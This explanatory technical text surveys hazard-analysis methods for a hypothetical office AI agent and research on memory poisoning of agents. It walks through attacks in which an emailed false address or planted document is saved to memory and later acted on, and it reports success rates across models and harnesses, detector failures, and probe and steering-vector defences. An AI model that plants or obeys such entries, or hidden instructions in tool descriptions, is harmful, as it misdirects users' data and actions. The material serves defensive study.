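The 16 flows leave out what happens inside the harness. If the harness shortens long conversations, as Codex does, the shorter version might omit a restriction that the employee set an hour earlier. The team would need to treat this step as another node, which would add 44 cells.

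The four properties also omit the data's destination, although sending a harmless file to the wrong person can do serious damage. The team might notice this hazard under "content" if it counts the recipient's address as part of the message. Making destination a fifth property would be more reliable and would add 176 cells, for a total of 880.

Guiochet warns that there is no systematic way to adapt guidewords to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever adapts them. Qi and colleagues also call guideword selection quite subjective, since experts may use different words for the same cause. Making the table very detailed doesn't solve this, because teams have limited time and the number of combinations grows quickly.

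Even with a good guideword table, someone has to think of the hazard in each cell. Guiochet's three projects show how differently analysts can respond to a table. He distinguishes deviations that analysts considered from those they went on to interpret. The table below gives his figures for messages between people and robots, and the total number of hazards each study found.

| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations interpreted | Share interpreted | Hazards found in the whole study |
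|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot with an arm | 1,397 | 589 | 42% | 21 |
| Walking aid for patients | 676 | 163 | 24% | 16 |
| Factory robot that carries parts | 2,196 | 87 | 4% | 28 |

Guiochet describes the three projects as about equally complex, so some of the variation probably comes from the analysts, who were different people with different training. The study with the smallest share of interpreted deviations also found the most hazards. A customer therefore can't judge a study by how many cells are filled in.

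Every cell is still worth considering because a hazard may come up only once. In the study of the walking aid, the hazard that the robot would unbalance a patient and cause a fall came up 88 times in the analysis of tasks and messages, but the hazard that it would get in the way of medical staff during an emergency came up only once. If the analyst had stopped when hazards began to recur, the study could easily have missed the second hazard. Robotics experts had not mentioned it at an earlier workshop, although the guideword study found every hazard they had identified.

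Cells also depend on conditions that the table doesn't show. Guiochet's example is lighting, which can change the consequences of a robot's mistake. For an agent, the equivalent is the rest of the context. A retrieved note containing "the client has agreed" does little harm when the employee asks for a summary, but it can be dangerous when a stranger has emailed to ask for a contract.

### How many hazards these studies find

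Nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards to check a study against, so researchers have compared studies with accident records, other teams' work and the results of other methods.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a databank. They judged that HAZOP and three other methods would have identified 55% of the contributing causes in advance. The share was 66% for physical causes, 49% for human ones and 33% for those involving management and information.

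These figures combine all four methods and depend on the researchers' judgement of what an analysis would have found. They may be optimistic, since it is easier to see how a method could have revealed a cause once the cause is known. The office agent's hazards mostly involve people and information, where the methods did worst. The percentages themselves may not apply to agents, though, because plants in the 1980s were very different.

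For his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas had several analysts study the same system independently. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports his main figures. HAZOP identified 89% of the known hazards of the kind it is designed to find, and 71% of those that appeared in accident reports. The analysts' results for hazards agreed completely in only one of his three experiments. Agreement fell as low as 50% when he also counted deviations and lasting conditions that contribute to accidents.

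Suokas concluded that HAZOP's search is more like a rule of thumb than an algorithm that always gives the same result. This fits the distinction between the table and what people write in it. Experience doesn't always help. Caseley and colleagues mention a case in which the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards.

Caseley and colleagues also compared the hazard lists of two companies competing for the same British defence contract. Both used HAZOP along with checklists and experience from similar projects, and they spent almost the same amount of time on early safety work. Independent auditors matched the hazards on the two lists.

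| Stage | First company | Second company | On both lists | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 |

At the midpoint, fewer than half of the known hazards were on both lists. By the end, each company had identified almost 90% of the hazards the two had found between them. Some of the remaining differences came from their different designs, but others were simple omissions. The unmatched hazards included excessive vibration, which only one company had listed, and inadequate ventilation, which only the other had listed.

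The companies also disagreed about how serious the hazards were. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards on both final lists, but for two others, one company chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". The auditors could explain most of the large differences. For example, one design used more toxic materials. But the disagreement matters for a team that plans to examine only its most serious cells closely.

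The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports better results from its own experiments. At several sites, it had two equally expert teams carry out separate HAZOPs of the same industrial unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy gives few details of how it counted, and it has an interest in showing that good teams get good results.

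The overlap between two teams' findings can't reveal the hazards that both missed. Teams with similar training are likely to share some blind spots. This is a particular problem for agents because few people have much experience with attacks on memory or tool descriptions.

Evidence on STPA is thinner. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group analysed a train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different technique for each. The techniques were STPA; fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to its causes; and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which considers how each component could fail.

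| Technique | Reported recall | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.44 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.23 | 88 minutes |

Recall here means the number of safety requirements found with one technique divided by the total from all three. The unrounded figures add up to exactly 1, which would happen if the three lists never overlapped or if the researchers counted a requirement again each time it appeared on another list. Either way, the figures measure each technique's share of the combined output. They don't show that students using STPA found 44% of the requirements that existed, because nobody knew the true total.

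The experiment therefore shows only that beginners found more requirements with STPA but needed more time. It didn't include HAZOP, so it doesn't help a team choose between the two methods. Using both makes sense for the office agent because they have different starting points. HAZOP is better at finding the missing rule about client names, and STPA is better at finding harm that results from routine steps.

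### STRIDE and missed threats

Software teams are more likely to know STRIDE, a method from Microsoft that assumes an attacker from the start. Its name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen explain in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* that the analyst first draws a diagram of how data moves through the system. Each type of element in the diagram is associated with some or all of six kinds of threat. An outside user can be involved in spoofing and repudiation, for instance, while a running program is open to all six. Data flows and data stores are both open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. For each combination of element and threat, the analyst works through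 a tree of more specific threats and decides which apply.

The office agent's 16 flows and four kinds of stored data would give 60 combinations, not counting those for programs and outside users. The team can complete this table too, but it has the same limits as the others. An early version of Microsoft's software generated a long list of threats for the analyst to prune. Its replacement generated only the combinations and left people to think of the threats.

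Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE on 57 computer science students over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analysed an online newspaper system from about 50 pages of documentation. In the third year, the students analysed a similar system that already had controls on who could log in and what they could do. The researchers concluded that STRIDE is not hard to learn but takes a fair amount of time, and that many threats go undetected.

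Students may miss threats that professionals would find, but many teams that now have to assess agents are also new to the task, so the result is relevant to them. It also shows that a method designed with attackers in mind can still miss threats.

### Studies written by language models

A language model can fill in 704 cells in minutes. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of HAZOP worksheets produced by language models. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same engineering diagram of a process plant and the same instructions, then compared the resulting worksheets with one prepared by experts.

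All four worksheets looked convincing, with F1 scores above 86% for similarity to the experts' version. F1 combines how much of the output matches the reference with how much of the reference appears in the output. But only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were semantically valid, meaning they made sense as hazards of that plant. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet, but even if 37% were valid, that would be only about 13.

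HAZOP worksheets use much of the same vocabulary whatever the plant, which may explain how a document can resemble an expert's and still be mostly wrong. An auditor should therefore not treat similarity to a good study as evidence of quality. The models' proposed safeguards also relied too much on procedures for people to follow and too little on changes to the design.

Newer models are much more capable than these four and would probably produce more valid scenarios. The validity figures also don't measure completeness, which depends on how many hazards the study misses. A model that writes many invalid scenarios wastes reviewers' time, but it could still be useful if it includes a hazard that the participants had overlooked.

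*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that leaves less to the model. Ordinary code creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and the four types of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot with a specific unsafe action or explain why none applies, so the table covers every combination by construction.

The model still freely lists the losses and hazards and writes the control structure before the code creates any slots. If it leaves the employee out of the control structure, the tool creates no slots for approvals, and the finished table will still look complete. For the office agent, the team should draw the control structure itself and check it against the harness's code.

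Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse its own design. They checked the output for 29 safety principles, 21 about how to carry out an analysis and eight about the software around the model, such as keeping a log of every call. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 covered 18 of the 21 and all eight. A weaker pair covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight, although the tool gave both pairs the same kind of table. The researchers searched for patterns of words, so a principle counted as covered if the topic came up, even if the models handled it badly.

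One hazard Tetteh and colleagues identified is that someone could tamper with a system's description to steer the analysis. In the office agent's case, the firm that runs the external server could influence the team's hazard study if the team gives a model that server's tool descriptions to analyse. A hidden instruction in a description could lead the model to mark that server's cells as not applicable. A person should therefore read the original descriptions and check those cells without relying on the model's summary.

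## Following a memory entry from writing to action

The hazard study treated memory retrieval as one of 16 separate flows. An attack on memory uses at least two of them, a write in one session and a retrieval in a later one.

Suppose a stranger emails the office agent, claiming that one of the employee's colleagues has a new email address, and the agent saves the address to memory. Three weeks later, the employee asks the agent to send that colleague a draft contract. The harness retrieves the entry, the model addresses the email to the stranger, and the employee approves it because the name looks right.

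The attack is split across two sessions. In the first, the agent reads an email and saves a contact detail, which is part of its job. In the second, it sends an email the employee asked for to a saved address, and the stranger's message is no longer in the context. Someone who reviewed either log alone would probably find nothing wrong.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested attacks like this on agents that handle mail and calendars. Across five memory designs and four models, the agents stored the planted content in about 98% of attempts, and it then changed their behaviour at an average rate of about 60%. Scanning incoming mail was unreliable. A detector built on GPT-5.4-mini caught 85% of the planted messages that gave orders, but only 6% of those that politely stated something false.

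### Written, retrieved and used

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this sleeper memory poisoning and describe it with two formulas. Let M be the contents of the memory store, U the user's request with any attached document, and W the process that decides what to save. After the session, the store contains

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later session the user makes a new request, U′. A retrieval process R selects entries from the store, and the model G produces the response

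y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The attacker controls only the document inside U. The attack succeeds if W saves the planted entry, R later selects it, and y follows it instead of what the user wanted. The document doesn't appear in the second formula, so a check on the later session can examine only the stored entry.

The end-to-end rate is a product of conditional rates:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if written and retrieved)

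In one test of GPT-5.4 on 100 cases, the model saved 94 planted entries, the retrieval process selected 90 of those, and the model acted on 41. The overall rate of 41.0% is the product of the rates at the three stages (94.0% × 95.7% × 45.6%).

### The experiments of May 2026

Pulipaka and colleagues built 700 pairs, each with an ordinary document and a false memory to plant through it. The false memory concerned conversation in 500 pairs, such as an invented preference for a brand, and an agent's actions in the other 200, such as where to send files. They used one model, Kimi K2.5, to both propose and criticise wordings for the attack until they had a template that worked with many documents.

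The researchers tested six models with two ways of managing memory. In one, the model saves memories itself by calling a tool. In the other, a separate memory manager reads the conversation and selects what to save. The table shows how often the false memory reached the store.

| Model | Conversation goals, model saves | Conversation goals, manager saves | Action goals, model saves | Action goals, manager saves |
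|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The manager received only the user's request and the assistant's reply, not the document, so the false memory had to pass through the reply. A team reading the code would find no line that sends documents to the manager and might conclude that documents can't reach the store.

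The success rate also depended heavily on which attack was tested. An earlier published attack, which hides the false memory in a fake user review, worked on GPT-5.5 in 4.2% of the conversation cases, while the new template worked in 99.8%.

For the later sessions, the researchers wrote some requests related to the planted memory and some unrelated to it. Here a manager chose which entries to retrieve. The ranges cover all six models.

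| Stage | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, conversation goals | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Retrieved, action goals | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Used, conversation goals | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Used, action goals | 60–89% | 6–17% |

The low retrieval rates for unrelated requests depend on the manager, which can reject every entry as irrelevant. A similarity search with a fixed quota returns entries even when none are relevant. When the researchers used one to pick the five closest entries from a store of 40 to 60, it returned 98 to 99% of the planted action entries even for unrelated requests. The office agent also has a fixed quota, of three entries. A planted entry competes with more entries in its store of 200, but the team still can't assume that an unrelated request is safe.

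Pulipaka and colleagues report coupled end-to-end rates for every model except DeepSeek. When a manager retrieved entries for related requests, the attack succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9% of conversation cases. For action goals, the rate was 60.0 to 66.0% on four models and 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the requests were unrelated, the rates were at most 1% for conversation cases and 5% for action goals. Sonnet saved only three entries out of 100, but the manager retrieved all three and Sonnet acted on each of them, so its resistance in this test came entirely from the writing stage.

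A team that measures the stages separately can't multiply the results to get the coupled rate. For Sonnet's conversation goals, the separate rates of 64.2%, 91% and 69% multiply to about 40%, but the coupled rate was 52.0%. Part of the gap comes from using different samples. Sonnet was also more likely to act on entries it had saved. It used 69% of planted entries overall, but 82.5% of those that it had saved and the manager had retrieved.

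### The same model in another provider's set-up

In a further experiment, Pulipaka and colleagues ran three of the models in each other's set-ups. They swapped the system prompt, the tool for saving memories, the place where memories appear in the context and the way the harness presents documents. The table shows how often each model saved the false memory in 100 cases.

| Model | GPT-style set-up | Claude-style set-up | Gemini-style set-up |
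|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 went from almost always saving the false memory to almost never doing so, with no change to its weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model in the main experiment, saved it in 77% of cases in the GPT-style set-up. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness, so a team that moves its agent to a new harness has to test it again even if the model stays the same.

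The set-ups were reconstructions, some based on leaked prompts, so the figures may not match the providers' products exactly. Results also differ between models in the same harness. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) ran six other models with the same simple memory system and no defence. Planted items later caused a wrong action in 2% of cases with Claude Haiku 5.5, 43% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 93% with Llama 4 Maverick. The planted texts were fixed templates, not adapted to the model, so a determined attacker might do better.

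### Four write channels and nine vulnerabilities

A team that wants to cover memory completely needs to know every way an entry can get into the store. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four write channels:

1. Instruction: some text tells the agent to save something, and the agent saves it as given.
2. Policy: the system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems useful, and the model judges what qualifies.
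3. Compaction: the conversation grows too long or the session ends, and the model writes a summary into memory.
4. Skill: the agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a procedure to reuse.

They also list nine vulnerabilities that let an attacker exploit these channels. By MITRE's definitions, most are weaknesses, because they describe general conditions rather than flaws in one product.

| Level | Vulnerability | Channels |
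|---|---|---|
| Model | It can't reliably separate instructions from data | Instruction |
| Model | It loses track of which source a text came from | Policy, compaction |
| Prompt | The rule about what to save is vague | Policy |
| Prompt | The instructions for summarising ignore sources | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks an entry before the harness saves it | Instruction, policy, compaction |
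| System | Text from all sources shares one context | Instruction, policy, compaction |
| System | Outside text can be made long enough to set off a summary | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks a new skill | Skill |
| System | The agent revises a skill after each use and builds on any bad step | Skill |

The paper gives no argument that either list is complete. Its distinction between stored text fixed by an instruction and stored text fixed by the model's judgement does cover every case. But the four channels also depend on what triggers the write, and nothing limits the possible triggers to these four. In Motwani's memory system, for example, the harness merges entries on the same topic every five sessions. This write is triggered by a schedule and takes old memory as input, so it doesn't clearly fit any of the four channels. The office agent can also write to its own instruction file,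 which the harness loads in every session. Whether that counts as a memory write depends on the definition.

The number nine is also somewhat arbitrary. Dash and colleagues describe the missing check on skills as structurally equivalent to the missing check on other entries, so someone else might have counted them as one vulnerability and reached eight. The last vulnerability applies to only one of the two agents they tested, Hermes, and testing a third agent might have revealed a tenth.

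All nine concern writing, although the paper's experiments show that reading matters too. The researchers ran 3,240 test cases on Hermes and OpenClaw, using the model GPT-OSS-120B for both. Hermes saved the planted content in 66.67% of cases on average and OpenClaw in 34.25%. Of the saved entries, 64.70% influenced a later session in Hermes but only 17.40% in OpenClaw. Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a tool for it.

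Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who can talk to the agent as users, and also exclude memory stores shared by several users. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) include both in *MemPoison*, since one member of a shared workspace could plant an entry that affects everyone else. Their attack succeeded in 95% of test queries to a personal assistant that used Mem0, a memory system that extracts and rewrites facts before storing them. An older attack had succeeded 72% of the time on plain storage but only 2% on Mem0.

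The researchers seem aware that their lists may be incomplete. They recommend monitoring what the agent stores because this could catch "novel attack classes that no prior enumeration would anticipate." A team can use the four channels as a checklist, but before claiming to have covered every channel, it should search its own harness for all code that can change the memory store.

### What happens over many sessions

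An entry can also change after the agent writes it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, therefore treat memory as a sequence of states. If Mₜ is the store after session t, τₜ is everything that happened in that session and xₜ is the user's request, then

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ) and cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here U is the operation that updates the memory store, ρ is the retrieval process, and cₜ is the retrieved text. Each session reads what earlier sessions wrote and then writes something new, so planted content can be copied into later entries.

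The benchmark has 155 sequences of up to 60 task sessions each. The attacker's text appears once, usually in the first session, and ordinary tasks follow. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences that stay within one kind of work, with attack text tuned to each memory system.

| Memory system | Written | Retrieved in later sessions | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
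|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Graphiti had the fewest affected tasks of the five, although it would have ranked worst in a test of memory writes alone. It stores whole episodes but returns short facts drawn from them, which can leave out the planted content.

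Yang and colleagues also distinguish persistence, where the original entry stays in the store, from propagation, where a later session writes the planted content into another entry. In A-MEM, about 63% of the retrievals that contained planted content included such a copy. A team that deleted the original entry could leave the copies behind.

The effect of delay varied too. In sequences that mixed different kinds of work, the share of affected tasks fell over time for four systems, but more than 30 sessions after the attack it was still about 15% in Letta. The researchers then filled the stores with an average of 48 harmless conversations before the attack. Letta, which had been the most affected system, now had no affected tasks. In Memora only 5.3% of later tasks were affected, but these were spread over 45.2% of the sequences. Tests on a nearly empty store may therefore do little to predict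 how an attack would affect the office agent, which already has 200 entries.

### What the interface list leaves out

The office agent's list has one exit for memory writes and one entry point for retrieved memory entries. The list can be complete without showing how the two connect. Text from any of the other eight entry points can lead to a memory write, and a retrieved entry can influence any of the six other exits. That gives 8 × 6 = 48 routes through memory, of which 32 end at an exit that nobody reviews. The list also doesn't show how long an entry has been in the store, where it came from or how many times the agent has used it.

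The harness can record all of this when it saves or retrieves an entry. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes storing each entry's content with its origin, scope, time of writing and the kind of action it may support. The harness has to take the origin from the channel that delivered the text, because an attacker can write a false origin into the text.

Louck describes three ways a memory entry's origin can get lost. The agent may summarise a web page in its own words, so that the note looks like its own. A trusted tool may return text that an attacker supplied. Or an attacker may plant the same claim in several places, so that the entries seem to confirm one another. For the first two, Louck proposes labelling anything derived from untrusted text as untrusted. For the third, repeated claims count as confirmation only if they come from independent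 trusted sources. *MemLineage* (2026) also keeps a graph of which entries the agent derived from which others, which would help a team find copies of a planted entry.

Louck used a program to check all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. In these states, no untrusted entry caused a consequential action without either two independent trusted sources or the user's fresh approval. The result holds only if every origin label is correct. If the office agent's harness labelled all mail as trusted, the stranger's false address would pass the check.

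Recording the origin also doesn't guarantee that the model will take it into account. When Motwani showed the models a label on each entry, attack success fell to 0 or 1% on four of them but stayed at 15% on GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% on Llama 4 Maverick. When the harness enforced the labels, an attack succeeded only if the simulated user approved it.

Even with no attacker present, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user. The share fell by 3 to 14 points, to 86% for every model, because suppliers sometimes really do change their bank details by email.

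Merging entries also caused a problem when the labels were visible but not enforced. A merged entry took the lowest trust level of its parts, so something the user had said could become untrusted and expire after 20 sessions. The office agent could lose the employee's rule about client names this way if the harness merged it with a note from a stranger's email.

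## When memory contents change the model's internal state

Origin labels and scans work on the text of a memory entry, but the model converts that text into numbers, and those numbers shape its next action. A stored entry therefore takes effect inside the model, so a team that lists an agent's parts one at a time needs a way to record the connection between the memory store and the model.

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

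A language model first replaces each token in a text with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers (28 in Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model). In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and the layer adds what it computes to the vector at each position. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce it next.

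These vectors are the model's activations, also called its internal representations. Training fixes the model's weights, while the activations depend on the text the model is reading. When the office agent's harness retrieves the false address for the employee's colleague, the weights stay the same, but the activations at every later position can change, including the position where the model begins its next tool call.

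A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p = σ(w·v + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here v is an activation vector, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the text belongs to some class, such as documents that contain an injection. Researchers choose w and b by training the probe on texts whose class they know. They usually measure its quality by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random member of the class above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

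A steering vector changes a model's activations without changing the words in its context. To make one, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and average the activations at one layer for each set. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction, d. In a later run, they replace the activation v at that layer with v + m·d, and the model behaves more like it did on the first set, or less if m is negative.

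### A theorem about separate layers

The seven layers in Chu's survey, such as memory and tool execution, are parts of the agent, not layers of the neural network. Chu argues that a defence in one layer can't detect an attack in another. If so, a team has good reason to list the attack surface layer by layer and put a defence in each.

The argument assigns each layer a "representation", the kind of data in which attackers write their attacks and defences look for them. For tool execution it is the structured results that tools return, and for memory it is embedding vectors, the numerical summaries that a harness uses to search stored text. Let Xᵢ be the data that a defence reads in layer i, and let f be the rule by which it raises an alert. The defence is "pure" if f depends on nothing but Xᵢ. Suppose an attack in a different layer leaves the probability distribution of Xᵢ unchanged. Then

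P(f(Xᵢ) raises an alert, with the attack) = P(f(Xᵢ) raises an alert, without it)

Whether the defence raises an alert depends only on Xᵢ, which has the same distribution in clean and attacked runs, so an alert is equally likely in both. If the defence raises a false alarm in 1% of clean runs, it will also raise an alert in 1% of attacked runs, which makes it useless against this attack.

The problem is the assumption that Xᵢ doesn't change. In the main text, Chu derives it from the claim that the layers' representations are disjoint, meaning that no piece of data belongs to two layers. This doesn't follow, because a change in one layer can still cause a change in another, just as burning wood sets off a smoke detector that samples only the air. The version in Chu's appendix avoids this gap by defining the attack as one that leaves the distribution of Xᵢ unchanged. That makes the proof valid,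 but the theorem then covers only attacks that leave no trace in the data the defence reads.

When the harness retrieves a planted memory entry, it copies the text into the context and the model computes activations from the resulting tokens, so the entry does affect the model's internal state. Chu gives a perplexity filter, which flags improbable sequences of tokens, as an example of a defence that can't observe the memory layer. But after retrieval, the planted text is part of the sequence that the filter checks. The filter may well miss it, since a sentence that gives somebody's email address isn't improbable, but the theorem no longer implies that it must.

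Chu describes the foundation layer's representation as token sequences in the perplexity example and as trained weights elsewhere. If the representation is the weights, a retrieved memory entry does leave it unchanged, but then the perplexity filter doesn't belong to that layer. Activations don't fit either description well, because they depend on both the weights and the text.

Chu concedes that the theorem doesn't cover defences that read several representations, or attacks whose payload spans more than one. Chu also notes that dangerous attacks often cross layers, and one of the survey's three main examples starts with a tool result and continues through memory. The theorem is therefore of little use for analysing many of the attacks that most concern Chu.

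A defence can miss an attack stored in memory if it reads the wrong data at the wrong time. If an office agent saved a false address three weeks ago, a scanner that reads only today's mail receives the same input whether or not the entry is in the store, so it can't detect the attack. A scanner that reads the assembled context does receive the entry, though it may still miss the attack.

To claim coverage, the team needs to record how the layers connect as well as what each contains. A cross-layer path is a route by which something introduced in one part of the system takes effect in another. The false address follows such a path from the stored entry to the retrieved text, the tokens, the activations and the recipient field of an email. All nine of the office agent's entry points lead into the context, so text from any of them can change the activations, and the team can list nine such paths.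 The list covers the routes by which outside text can affect the model's internal state, but not what effects the text will have.

### Probes on the document that plants the entry

Pulipaka and colleagues tested how often models save and use false memories, and also trained probes to distinguish clean documents from documents carrying their memory attack. They averaged the activations over the text and tried different layers in six models. The best single-layer probe had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the model, and middle-to-late layers worked best. As few as 125 training documents were enough for an AUROC above 0.95.

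They also found that in every vulnerable model, attention to the attack text was higher when the attack succeeded than when it failed, by a factor of about 1.6 in Gemma-4-26B and 1.75 in Qwen-3.6-35B. But GPT-OSS-20B also attended somewhat to the attack text and never saved the false memory in the sample they tested, so attention alone doesn't predict success.

A probe trained on one model performed at about chance level on another. When the researchers put different models' activations into a shared set of coordinates based on the directions of greatest variation, AUROC across models was only 0.48 to 0.54. Two models can carry the same information along different axes. Rotating one model's activations to match the other's raised AUROC to 0.74 to 0.85 for nearly all pairs, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for probes trained on the target model itself. The signature of the attack is therefore partly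 shared across models, but a team that changes its model has to realign or retrain the probe and then test it again.

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 might catch 95% of injected documents while flagging 5% of clean ones. If one document in 1,000 carries an injection, the probe would flag about 53 clean documents for every injected one it caught.

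These probes also cover only the writing stage. They read the model's activations while the context contained the attacker's document, which was worded to get something saved. In a later session the model reads only the saved entry, which might look like an honest one, such as a note that the user wants exported files sent to a certain address. A good score on the document is no evidence that the probe would react to the entry, so the team needs to test the retrieval stage separately.

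### How a probe's score can mislead

Probes can pick up the wrong signal. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied two content guards, models that label prompts safe or unsafe. They disguised harmful prompts in 19 ways, including ciphers and invisible characters, and used a probe to test whether each guard's activations still carried the harmful content. An ordinary significance test suggested that the probe could measure this for 17 of the disguises on one guard and 12 on the other.

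Most of these results disappeared under stricter controls. Harmful and harmless prompts in the collection differed in length, so the probe could score well by responding to length. Controlling for this left six disguises for one guard and seven for the other. The researchers then required the probe to do clearly better than it did on disguises that the guard's underlying model couldn't decode at all, which left four for each guard. Testing on prompts that the probe hadn't seen in training removed one more. In the memory experiments, an injected document is a clean document with text added, so a memory probe could also be responding to length and needs the same controls.

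The study also found that the guard's activations sometimes carried the harmful content when its verdict was "safe". With invisible characters between the letters, this happened for 8% of prompts on one guard and 7% on the other. Information can be present in a model but have no effect on its decision, or too little to change it. To find out what does affect the decision, researchers have to change the activations and observe the result.

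### Tracing an injection to the action

In *Readable Before Actionable* (October 2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues studied prompt injection, mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B. They first tested whether a probe on the model's activations could distinguish instructions from data. Their prompts contained the same command, such as a request to add two numbers, either as something to execute or as part of a note to summarise. They varied the quotation marks independently of the command's role and tested the probe on prompts where the link between the two was the reverse of the one in training. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.924, while a classifier that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508. This suggests that the activations carried some information about the text's role beyond its format.

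They then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. One prompt asked for the weather and the other for a sum, and the model had to name the right tool for each. The researchers copied the vector at the last position before the answer from the weather run into the sum run, one layer at a time. They also split the difference between the two vectors into a role part and a remainder. If d is the role direction with length 1, h the original vector and h′ the one from the other run, the role part is d(d·(h′ − h)). The table shows how often each copy changed the chosen tool.

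| Layer | Whole vector copied | Role part only | Remainder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

A probe could identify the role in earlier layers, but changing the role there had almost no effect on which tool the model chose. A monitor at layer 12 could therefore score very well while reading a signal that has little effect on the model's choice at that layer.

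In this experiment, both prompts in each pair were genuine user requests, so they differed in the tool they called for, not in their role. The result shows that the choice of tool is sensitive to this direction, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction to decide whom to obey. Yu and colleagues note the same limitation.

They also ran attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that agents carry out with tools. From earlier runs, they calculated the average difference between the activations of hijacked agents and agents that had resisted. Weakening the activations along this difference at layer 20, just before the agent acted, reduced successful attacks from 84.4% to 31.3% of 96 runs. The same edit at a random position left the success rate at 83.3%. A single edit worked less well later in the network, particularly in long runs. Among runs of three or more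 steps, attacks succeeded in 38.6% after an edit at layer 20 and in 84.1% after one at layer 24. Editing at both layers 20 and 22 reduced the success rate across all runs to 27.1%.

The results for memory are the most relevant to the office agent. A direction learned from tool outputs cut attacks through tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4% but barely affected attacks through memory. A direction learned from memory cut memory attacks from 62.4% to 18.5%, and to 21.5% in a separate evaluation, but had little effect on attacks through tool outputs. Role was still readable across the channels, and the AUROC fell only from 0.972 to 0.958 after the researchers removed the part of the activations that identified the channel. Role can therefore be readable in every channel even when each channel needs its own correction.

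In the retrieval stage, probes had to separate trusted memory supplied by the system from untrusted memory retrieved by the harness. By layer 4, a probe could identify the role of tool outputs with 100% accuracy on a prompt template it hadn't seen, but the memory probe had reached only 58.6%, and it peaked at 95.3% in layer 24. This shows that the model can represent where memory text comes from, but not that it can tell true entries from false ones. All 200 of the office agent's memory entries reach the model by retrieval, so such a probe would probably score the false address much like the real ones.

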